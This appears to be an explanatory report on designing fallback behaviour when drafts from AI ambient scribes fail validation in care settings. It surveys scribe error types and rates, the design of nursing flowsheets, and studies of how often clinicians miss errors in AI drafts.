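# Designing fallback behavior when language model outputs fail validation in care settings

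## How a generated note reaches the patient record, and where it can be stopped

An ambient scribe is software that records a care conversation and drafts a clinical note from it. A speech recogniser transcribes the conversation, and a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting which words come next) drafts the note from the transcript. The note stays a draft until a clinician signs it. Most early users were physicians in outpatient clinics. Similar tools now write nursing assessments, discharge summaries and letters.

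Some drafts are broken, for instance cut off mid-sentence. Some contain a guess at something the microphone did not catch. Others contradict something already in the patient's record, such as an allergy, a medicine or an earlier note. Fallback is what the documentation system does instead of delivering such a draft. Designers have to decide this in advance because someone on the ward is usually waiting for the entry.

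### How widely hospitals use these tools

*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) provides the broadest count, based on customer data from Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States. It found that 62.6% of hospitals using Epic had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025. This probably overstates adoption, because a hospital counted as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a scribe anywhere or was still installing one. After adjustment for size, finances and other differences, the adoption rate was 70.2% among nonprofit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones.

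Physicians who have an AI scribe often don't use it. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial with 238 outpatient physicians, those who received a scribe used it in about a third of visits (33.5% with one product, 29.5% with the other). The trial ended in January 2025, and later reports are more positive. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned*, put adoption at Stanford Health Care at 48%, compared with the 30% executives had expected.

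Surveys of physicians show a similar trend. In early 2026, 28% of respondents to the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. By November, more than half of US physicians were using AI daily, according to a survey reported in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026), though that figure includes literature searches and many other uses besides notes.

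None of these figures counts nurses separately, and the only reports on nursing come from single sites. One nurse at Mercy, a health system based in Missouri, reported saving about two hours of charting in a 12-hour shift with Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, according to the American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026). That is one person's estimate, on a page that also promotes a webinar with Microsoft. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has better numbers, from China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan. Nurses there, who could choose whether to use the system, dictated and uploaded 32,724 notes in March 2025 and 65,417 in August.

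### From microphone to chart

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review covering dentistry and wider healthcare, describes five steps from conversation to patient record. A microphone captures the conversation. Speech recognition turns it into a transcript that labels who spoke. A language model drafts the note, sometimes also using material from the record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the final text goes into the record.

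If the microphone misses something, no later step can recover it from the recording. The speech recogniser then loses a little more. O'Kane and colleagues note that systems often misheard or dropped short replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be a patient's only yes or no. The model then selects what belongs in the note, which requires clinical judgment in a way that transcription does not.

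Whether anyone can go back to the recording depends on the product. At Singapore General Hospital, nursing supervisors dictate their investigations of falls and medication incidents to a scribe that keeps no audio. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the finished reports but could not rate their accuracy, because nothing remained to compare them with. Software that compares a draft with its source therefore has to run while the source still exists.

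In one comparison of products that O'Kane and colleagues cite, a draft for a 15-minute visit took about a minute, and most products left the clinician to copy and paste the text into the record. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a more direct connection at Stanford's emergency department. The scribe there splits the draft into four parts (history, examination, results, and assessment and plan), and each part fills its own section of the note in Epic within minutes. A further section documents that the clinician notified the patient and reviewed the text. Copying by hand is tedious, but it requires someone to act deliberately before the draft enters the record. When the software fills the sections itself, other safeguards have to make up for the loss of that step.

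The obvious place for automated checks is between the draft and the clinician, but the five steps in *For the record* show none there. O´Kane and colleagues list automatic flagging of omissions and unsupported content among possible future developments for dentistry. The Taiwanese system does have a check at this point. After the model writes a nursing note, the software verifies that the note's structure is intact before mapping its parts to fields in the hospital's information system. A structural check like this would not catch a wrong blood pressure in an otherwise complete note. The nurse reviews the content before uploading it.

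The clinician then reviews, edits and legally signs the machine-assisted draft. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency departments, describes this work as a new responsibility for clinicians. In many products, this step is the only check before the draft enters the chart, and reviewers miss some errors.

After a clinician signs a note, its content can spread to other documents. The same recording can also be used to generate patient letters and referrals, and some products suggest procedure codes. In *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models*, Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) had models extract medical orders (medicines, laboratory tests, imaging and follow-up visits) from conversations between doctors and patients. They also asked for the lines of conversation behind each order, so that a reader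 could trace it to its source. Signed notes are also used to generate later text. In the American Medical Association's survey, 28% of physicians used AI to produce chart summaries, up from 12% two years earlier. A false statement in a signed note can therefore reappear in a later summary, and checking the summary against the record will not catch the error because the record contains it too. Before signature, one correction is enough to stop the statement, but afterwards somebody has to amend the note and find the copies.

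### How nursing documentation differs

A physician's note is mostly prose about one encounter, but hospital nurses chart mainly in flowsheets, which are laid out like spreadsheets, with a column for each time and a row for each item to record, either as a selectable option or as free text. Jacques, Will and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record*, cite averages of 631 to 875 flowsheet entries per nurse in a 12-hour shift, or around one a minute. In their health system, in the northeastern United States, flowsheets took up 31% of the shift. The share may be quite different elsewhere. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* cautions against any universal figure because activity logs, direct observation and nurses' own estimates measure different things.

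Eight of the 20 nurses in focus groups run by Jacques and colleagues said they sometimes had to enter the same finding, such as a skin assessment, in several places. Monitors can also send vital signs straight to the chart. A dictated value may therefore conflict with one that a device or a colleague entered a few minutes earlier, and correcting an error in one row may leave the same error in another.

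Corbeil and colleagues at Microsoft built a method for turning speech into entries like these, which is a different job from writing prose. The method starts from the hospital's schema, which lists the flowsheet rows and the kind of value each row accepts. A schema can have thousands of rows, more than most models can take in at once, so a language model first divides the dictation into medically coherent segments. For each segment, a search finds the rows closest to it in meaning. The model then extracts the facts and converts them into values that those rows allow.

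Errors at this step can be hard to notice. If the search misses the right row, the model can't record the fact, and the nurse sees an empty cell that looks like any other. Corbeil and colleagues also found that models struggled to pick the value on a medical scale that matched the situation in the dictation. The form still accepts a wrong value if it is on the picklist.

The test sets from three hospitals held 149 dictations with 1,788 observations, an average of twelve per dictation. A fallback that rejects a whole dictation over one bad value therefore discards eleven other values on average.

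Nurses may also act on each other's entries within minutes, for example when deciding whether to give a medicine based on a blood pressure that a colleague charted five minutes earlier. At shift handover, nurses pass on much of the information by word of mouth, and not all of it reaches the chart. O'Kane and colleagues cite research in which 50.5% of the patient problems that nurses discussed aloud went undocumented. The clinicians in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* thought handovers were a promising use for scribes, partly because handovers have no formal documentation. A scribe could document them, but a check would then have little in the record to compare the draft with.

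Group conversations are harder still. On intensive care rounds, doctors, nurses, pharmacists and respiratory therapists talk in an open area and interrupt each other, sometimes within earshot of another team on its rounds. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, Verma, Bains and colleagues (2026) gave transcripts of simulated rounds to two language models that have since been replaced by newer ones. Both models left out some of the same items, including a nurse's concern about isolating a patient for flu.

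### An invented case

In this invented case, a ward nurse dictates an assessment of a 72-year-old patient two days after a right hip replacement. Blood pressure is 98/54. Pain is 6 out of 10 "on the left". The nurse reads out the pulse, but an alarm drowns out the number. The nurse does not inspect the wound. The patient mentions a childhood rash from penicillin, but the allergy field in the record reads "no known allergies".

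A language model can still turn this recording into a tidy note with a normal pulse, pain in the operated hip and a clean, dry wound. Nothing in the recording supports these findings, but a model may produce them because such phrases are common in notes from the second day after surgery. The mention of left-sided pain could be a slip of the tongue or a recognition error, or it could describe a new problem in the other leg. The blood pressure was captured clearly, and it is low enough that a colleague should see it soon.

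### Checks, triggers and responses

Validation means the automated checks that a draft must pass before the system shows it to anyone or files it. Three conditions trigger a fallback:

- The draft is malformed, meaning that it does not fit the form. In the invented case the model might put "98/54" into a field that accepts a single number.
- The draft is uncertain, meaning that the system has weak grounds for a statement or none. Any pulse value would qualify, and so would any description of the wound.
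- The draft contradicts the record. If it mentions the penicillin rash, it conflicts with "no known allergies".

The pain entry is harder to classify. The operation is recorded as being on the right side, but a patient can have pain on either side, so software can detect the mismatch but cannot tell whether it is an error.

When a check fails or cannot run, a system that fails closed delivers only content that has passed its checks, while a system that fails open delivers the draft anyway. For example, if the allergy list does not load, a system that fails open files the note without checking it against the list, and the nurse may never learn that the check was skipped.

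Either policy works badly if it treats the note as a single block. Failing open may put a made-up pulse in the chart, while failing closed delays the blood pressure along with the pulse, which has its own risks. In Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, junior doctors said that when their notes ran late, nurses had to rely on fragmentary spoken updates. If the system decides field by field, the nurse can confirm the blood pressure at once while the pulse remains unresolved.

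The system can respond to a failed check in five ways. It can retry, generating the draft or field again, usually with a more specific instruction. It can abstain, leaving a field or the whole note unwritten and marking the gap. The Singapore scribe does this with visible placeholders for missing information, which the supervisor must resolve before submitting the report. It can insert a template default, which is fixed text or a preset value that no model generated. It can hand off the unresolved draft or field to a named person. Or it can return the nurse to manual charting, the only response that still works when the scribe is down.

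## What goes wrong in generated notes, and how often

A documentation system needs one of these responses more often when its drafts are wrong more often, and published error rates vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The rate depends partly on the product, but also heavily on what a study counts as an error and whether it counts sentences or whole notes.

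### Four kinds of error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, sorted the errors of three commercial scribes into four classes that earlier audits had also used:

- An omission is something the encounter established that the draft leaves out. In one consultation the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note contained the advice that followed from this but no diagnosis.
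- An unsupported addition, often called a hallucination, is a statement that nothing in the encounter or the record supports. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A colleague who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.
- Wrong content is something that did come up but that the draft gets wrong. A clinician specified up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the scribe wrote 500 mg four times a day, which is half the dose.
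- Misplaced text is irrelevant or sits under the wrong heading. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, give the example of a draft that included the patient's ability to use a computer.

One mistake can fit several classes. In one note that Fox and colleagues examined, the scribe listed a temperature the patient had taken at home among the vital signs, as if the clinician had measured it, and changed the value from 37°C to 13.7°C. The researchers classed this as an addition because nobody took a temperature during the consultation, but the number is also wrong. Software can easily reject 13.7°C as implausible, but 37°C would have looked normal even though the clinician hadn't measured it.

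In the invented case, describing the wound as clean and dry would be an unsupported addition, and leaving out the penicillin rash would be an omission. Recording the pain in the right hip would be wrong content if the nurse meant the left. The rash would be misplaced if it were recorded under social history, where nobody looks for allergies.

### A census of 565 notes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes, with one product writing two versions of each note. The consultations were 57 recordings of British primary care clinicians with actors as patients, 45 simulated visits to American outpatient clinics, and 40 scenarios the researchers wrote, most with deliberate traps. No real patients took part, and none of the material came from hospital wards. The researchers did the study at Composo and build evaluation tools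 commercially, so they benefit if buyers take such errors seriously. But they released their prompts, the confirmed errors and the transcript lines behind them, so others can check or repeat the count.

A language model, Claude Opus 5, searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each targeted one known kind of error, and the last covered anything else. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different developers then read the full note and transcript for each remaining candidate, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. When they disagreed, a third model decided. This left 618 confirmed findings. Several searches often found the same error, so the researchers estimate that these findings amount to about 265 distinct errors.

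Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%, 95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%) had at least one confirmed error. The traps did not inflate this figure, since the share was 18.3% for notes on the scenarios with traps and highest, at 43.4%, for notes on the British recordings. The share ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% by product, but this is not a fair ranking. The product with the lowest share received written transcripts, so its speech recogniser could not introduce errors, while the other two processed audio.

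Two clinicians checked samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had confirmed. One, a physician and co-author, agreed with 20 of 21 confirmed errors, and the other, who had no part in the study, agreed with all 12 in a separate sample. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The study doesn't show whether the models were too strict or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

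None of the products had access to a patient record. Many of the errors were invented patient names, sexes and visit dates, and a scribe connected to the hospital's system would normally have the correct ones. Excluding these errors lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%, but that figure is a recalculation, not a rate measured in connected scribes. Access to a record could also cause new errors, for example when the record disagrees with what the patient says, and the census could not test for those.

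### What the scribes got wrong

Allergies and medicines made up the largest group, with 111 of the 618 findings. Often the note left out the patient's answer to the allergy question, sometimes while recording a new prescription. Other notes replaced one medicine with another. Ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, became nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. These errors came from all three products and 33 consultations, so a bug in one vendor's product can't explain them.

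Invented identities came next, with 93 findings. One patient gave his name as John Smith, and the scribe recorded him as "a 32-year-old woman". When another patient's name was inaudible, the scribe supplied "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

For fallback design, the most worrying findings may be the 42 in which two of the products recorded physical examinations that could not have happened. They came from ten consultations, such as telephone calls, in which the transcript made clear that there was no examination. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the rash. The products had recorded what the patient said as something the clinician saw. In the invented case, the nurse does not inspect the wound, but if the patient says it feels fine, a scribe that makes this error could chart a wound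 assessment.

Scribes also recorded plans and options as if someone had already acted on them (46 findings in two groups). In one consultation, the clinician still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note recorded it as done. In another, the note recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. Nurses on a ward act on each other's entries, so if a planned dose is charted as given, the next nurse could skip it.

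Some groups of findings came from a single product or consultation. All 53 findings of missing diagnoses came from one product, probably because of how it lays out its notes. Another 11 findings came from one consultation, in which a clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately corrected this to an arm brace. Two products recorded that the clinician had applied the thumb splint. This case matters despite the small numbers because people often correct themselves when dictating. Corbeil and colleagues included such corrections in their synthetic nursing dictations to make the speech realistic.

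Mix-ups between left and right, like the possible one in the invented case, were rare. A search found 35 candidates, and four remained after checking.

Many of these errors occurred when the scribe lacked a piece of information, because the recording was unclear or the subject never came up, and wrote something specific instead of marking a gap. "Yesterday" became a calendar date, and "last December" became December 2025, which contradicted the patient's stated age. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products flagged an unknown, so nobody knows how often they fill gaps this way. Still, a filled field doesn't prove that anyone supplied the information. Scribes can mark gaps instead, as the one Teo and colleagues evaluated did with placeholders.

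### Other studies of scribe errors

The census used simulated consultations, but Taylor and colleagues studied real visits at the University of California, Davis, where 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of their own drafts. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and "accidental inclusions" in 9.3%, meaning details from the visit that the scribe included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person. They found no problems in 68% of the drafts. In 19 drafts (5.3%), the physician thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Another omitted the patient's reported weight loss and fatigue.

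These figures have their own weaknesses. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts they were asked to rate. They usually rated a draft a few hours after the visit, in a survey that took a median of 38 seconds to complete. The count leaves out any errors they did not notice. It may also include omissions that are matters of taste, because the survey defined an omission as anything the physician would have included.

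Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, measured errors per sentence rather than per note. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, and 50 doctors compared the notes with the transcripts. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained a hallucination. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% held relevant information that the note left out. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe.

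These percentages are far below 31.3%, but notes in this study averaged 29 sentences. The same counts come to 0.4 hallucinated sentences and almost four omitted ones per note. Both ways of reporting the errors are accurate, but the percentages make them seem rarer.

The rates also depended on how the researchers set up the model. In one experiment with 25 notes, major hallucinations rose from 4 when the model wrote each note directly to 25 when it first listed the facts in the transcript. The finding may not carry over to current models, but it shows that an error rate applies only to a particular configuration, and that a vendor can change the rate without changing the model.

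Hallucinations are more likely than omissions to be serious. Doctors in the study by Asgari and colleagues judged that 44% of the hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) tested seven commercial scribes on recordings of eight simulated consultations and found a similar pattern. Doctors rated 18.8% of the hallucinations as severe, compared with 17.6% of the factual inaccuracies and 5.3% of the omissions.

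But omissions were so common (83.8% of all errors) that they still made up 60% of the severe ones. The GPT-4 notes also had more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84). In the Davis pilot, the two were about equal. A fallback that responds only to false statements would therefore miss a large share of the serious errors. Omissions are also harder to respond to, because the draft contains no text to flag.

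Draper and colleagues also found more errors in summaries of harder conversations. The median summary had no errors for the headache consultation and five for the rash consultation. The clinician stated a clear diagnosis and plan in the headache case, but in the rash case the diagnosis was uncertain and the patient needed tests. Longer summaries did not have fewer errors or fewer severe errors.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, covers the largest number of real visits but gives the least detail about errors. Physicians used one of two scribes in about 15,000 visits. When a survey asked how often they noticed clinically significant inaccuracies, their answers averaged 2.7 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, or "occasionally". They reported one adverse event, which was mild. Nobody compared the notes with recordings, so "occasionally"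 only covers errors that the physicians noticed and remembered. The trial also lasted only two months, a short time for a wrong entry to cause harm that someone traces to the note.

### Why the rates differ

Fox and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the reviewer. They had the same model judge 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of their notes two times, with the same evidence but different instructions. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject a candidate if it could defend doing so or was uncertain. Under the lenient one, it had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

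The model upheld 9.3% of the candidate errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. This raised the share of the same notes flagged as having at least one error from 27.8% to 96.5%. Changing the reviewing model had a smaller effect. With the strict instruction, a model from another developer found errors in 54.8% of the notes.

The strict count is closer to the number of errors that are hard to dispute, and the lenient count is closer to the number of corrections a careful clinician might make before signing, so neither is the true rate. A hospital estimating how much editing a scribe will cause should look at the lenient count, while one deciding when to block a draft should probably start from the strict count.

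The instruction also changes which kinds of error appear common. Strict reviewers mostly upheld errors they could settle by looking at the text. They confirmed 32.2% of suspected wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because confirming an omission requires judging whether the fact belonged in the note. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were facts that appeared elsewhere in the note. An allergy mentioned in the last paragraph would not much help a nurse who finds the allergy field empty. The change was largest for text under the wrong heading, where the strict panel upheld 4.3% of candidates in the sample and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

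This helps to explain why omissions made up 23.1% of the errors in the census but between 54% and 86% in several earlier audits, where human reviewers applied their own sense of what a note should contain. When Fox and colleagues instead counted the share of notes with at least one omission, they got 15.4%, close to the 18% in the Davis pilot. That match could be a coincidence, because the two studies used very different methods.

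Human reviewers are also an inconsistent standard. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A buyer can learn very little from an error rate without knowing what the reviewers were told to count and whether they had the transcript. Repeating the count locally may be simpler. The model fees for the whole census came to about $530, although the hospital would need agreements that allow it to send patient conversations to outside model providers. A small sample would also leave a lot of uncertainty. With 115 notes, Fox and colleagues could only place the rate between 20.5% and 36.6%, a range too wide to separate two products that differ by ten points.

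### Errors in notes that people write

People also make mistakes in notes, and the census has no human-written notes for comparison. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. When they had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts the model received, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. A vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. The physicians' rate is high enough that the study may have counted ordinary clinical inferences as hallucinations.

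University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a broader comparison by researchers at the Veterans Health Administration. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including nurse care managers, wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the quality of each note without knowing who or what had written it. The human notes scored higher in all five cases.

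The gap between the clinicians' scores and the AI scribes' scores varied widely. According to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds*, it was largest for a back pain visit with background noise, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes 20.3. For a nurse care manager's visit with a heart failure patient, the scores were 38.4 and 32.8. In two visits with accented speakers, the difference was not statistically significant. The background noise result matters most for wards, where alarms and other conversations are constant. However, the clinicians may have had an easier task than usual, because they were writing notes from a recording rather than between patients.

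A smaller comparison came out the other way. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient clinics at Gold Coast Hospital in Australia. The scribe's notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The clinicians did slightly better on accuracy and the scribe on thoroughness and organisation. One senior clinician from the project team did all the scoring, so the Veterans study is stronger evidence. Both studies used versions of the same quality scale, which rewards tidy writing as well as accuracy, so a note can gain points for organisation even if it contains an invented allergy.

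Human errors also matter for fallback because checks against the record treat earlier notes as the reference, and people wrote most of those notes. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* points out that clinicians often copy text from one note to the next, including any mistakes. In the invented case, "no known allergies" could be an old error that several people have copied, and the penicillin rash could be correct.

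### Nursing and social care

No comparable count of errors seems to exist for nursing notes. *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing Documentation*, a study of German long-term care, describes the evidence on speech assistants as more limited for nurses than for physicians, and much of the evidence for nurses concerns time. Much of the research under way also concerns time. For example, *Ambient AI for Reducing Nursing Staff Documentation Time*, a 250-participant trial that the University of Wisconsin, Madison began in May 2026, tests software that drafts flowsheet entries for hospital nurses. Its stated aims are to reduce documentation time and improve nurses' wellbeing.

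The closest figure to an error rate for flowsheets comes from a 2026 competition based on the synthetic dictations of Corbeil and colleagues. Its schema has 193 types of observation, and *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) notes that the rare ones are harder to capture because the data contain few examples. *Team MKC at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (2026) reports one team's F1 score of 0.796. F1 combines the share of the system's entries that are correct with the share of the real observations it finds. If the two shares were equal, about one entry in five would be wrong and the system would miss about one observation in five.

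Dictations in this collection contain 13 observations on average, so a nurse would have to correct two or three in each one. Other systems may do better, but the competition used written text, and on a real ward speech recognition would add more errors.

It is hard to estimate how many errors that would add. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of earlier studies, cites word error rates from 7.4% for general dictation to 97–98% for nursing documentation. A system that gets almost every word wrong would be unusable, so the nursing figure is best treated as an outlier.

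Nurses who ran their own clinics took part in the Gold Coast trial. Of the 43 clinicians who answered its survey, 47% had seen hallucinations. Some of these concerned drug allergies, weight and blood pressure, which nurses chart every day. The results do not separate nurses from doctors, and the 47% is the share of clinicians who saw at least one hallucination, not the share of notes that contained one.

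The evidence for social care consists of interviews, which can show that errors happen but not how often. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, spoke to 39 social workers from 17 local authorities who had used transcription tools, according to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026). The social workers valued the time they saved. But the institute warned of a "great risk" that inaccurate information would enter care records, as Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026) reports.

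For now, designers of nursing software have to use figures from physicians' notes. The table below combines the two studies that report shares for most of the classes. In the census, 6.6% of findings did not fit any class. "Severe" means that four doctors gave an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The last column gives the fallback trigger that each kind of error could set off if a check detects it.

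| Error class | Share of errors, Fox and colleagues | Share of errors, Draper and colleagues | Rated severe, Draper and colleagues | Fallback trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 23.1% | 83.8% | 5.3% | Malformed, if a required field is empty; otherwise often none |
| Unsupported addition | 29.3% | 7.8% | 18.8% | Uncertain; contradicts the record, if the record says otherwise |
| Wrong content | 33.5% | 8.3% | 17.6% | Contradicts the record, if it holds the right value; malformed, if the form does not allow the value; otherwise uncertain |
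| Misplaced text | 7.4% | Not counted | Not rated | Malformed, if the field does not accept the text; otherwise often none |

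## What clinicians catch and miss when they review a draft

Hospitals often treat the clinician's signature as the fallback for every kind of error, assuming that someone who was in the room will notice a mistake in the draft. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026) points out that the signature is also the only check on text from a general chatbot, which staff can open in a browser without the hospital buying or installing anything.

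Clinicians who sign off on drafts catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. In the one trial that counted two kinds separately, doctors removed most of the statements the model had made up but missed most of the abbreviations it had misinterpreted.

### Planted errors in patient messages

Biro and colleagues published a simulation study of reviewers in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated reply they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot,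 and one treated a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as having a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the ketoacidosis. On average, they missed errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the 20 physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, but at least 65% left the error in. So at least four physicians edited each faulty draft and still sent the error. A log of their edits would have looked like evidence of careful review.

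Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. If so, physicians could be even less vigilant in practice wherever fewer than four in 18 drafts contain serious errors.

There are also reasons to expect real reviewers to do better. No patient was waiting for these replies, and physicians may read more carefully when one is. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots clinicians nearly always needed to edit AI replies before sending them. Catching three of the four errors also required medical judgment about a stranger's message, whereas a clinician reviewing a scribe's draft can compare it with a conversation from a few minutes earlier. The misspelled medicine is the error most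 like those scribes make, but at least 13 physicians missed that too.

### Additions and abbreviations in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial from October 2026 in which researchers randomised 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to one of two kinds of discharge document. Doctors either assembled the document from standard templates or edited a draft written by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

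Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. At those rates, doctors reviewing drafts with 50 errors of each kind would miss about 9 additions and 36 wrong expansions.

These estimates are imprecise because there were only 22 errors of each kind. The 95% confidence intervals are about 4 to 19 for surviving additions and about 26 to 43 for surviving expansions. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, although the calculation treats every error as independent and one hurried doctor could account for several.

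The trial did not test why doctors missed the wrong expansions. These may be harder to spot than unsupported additions because they concern something the doctor wrote, rather than something the doctor does not remember. "PT", for example, can mean physiotherapy, prothrombin time (a blood clotting test) or simply "patient". If the model picks the wrong meaning, the sentence may still sound like ordinary clinical prose.

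A nurse who dictates will use fewer abbreviations than a doctor who types, but scribes make similar substitutions from speech. In the census by Fox and colleagues, a scribe changed ibuprofen to nifedipine, so the note still had a medicine where a reader would expect one. Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians catch such errors, so the abbreviation figure is the closest available guide.

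### Polished text and automation bias

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) studied review under time pressure at NYU Langone Health in New York. It covered the hospital course, the part of a discharge summary that recounts the stay, for 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023. Each admission had one version by the patient's own physicians and one by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models built into Epic. Ten resident physicians read each patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each version, without knowing which was which. Eight senior physicians, who also did not know, then compared the edited pairs.

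The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. But the senior physicians judged the edited AI version to have more false or invented content in 52 of 200 comparisons, and the edited physician version to have more in 19. They saw no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight, and the edited AI versions were more complete.

This doesn't prove that the residents overlooked more errors in the AI text. Nobody counted the errors before editing, so the AI drafts may have contained more to begin with. The models also couldn't read a whole chart, so the tool fed them summaries of summaries, which often muddled the order of events. Newer models don't need that workaround.

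In Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*, lead author William Small described the danger as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The term doesn't quite fit this study, because the residents did not know which text came from a machine, although some may have guessed from the style. Polished writing alone may make a reader less suspicious, in which case a banner warning that AI wrote the draft won't solve the problem. NYU Langone responded by linking each fact in a summary to the note it came from.

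The clearest experimental evidence of automation bias comes from medical imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which software suggested a score for how suspicious each mammogram looked, and some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Readers were right about 80% of the time when the software was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was right only 45.5% of the time, the middle group 24.8% and the least experienced group 19.8%.

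Warnings and training may not help much either. The same review cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after learning the system was unreliable. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy.

Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like the mammography one as grounds for a hypothesis, and the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effect is in practice. AI support can also improve results when it is usually right. In a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women, it raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Reading a mammogram also differs from reviewing a note, because the reader has only the image, while a nurse may remember the patient. The simulated experiment shows how far a wrong suggestion can sway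 an expert, but its percentages are of little use for estimating the effect on documentation review.

### Why edit counts do not measure vigilance

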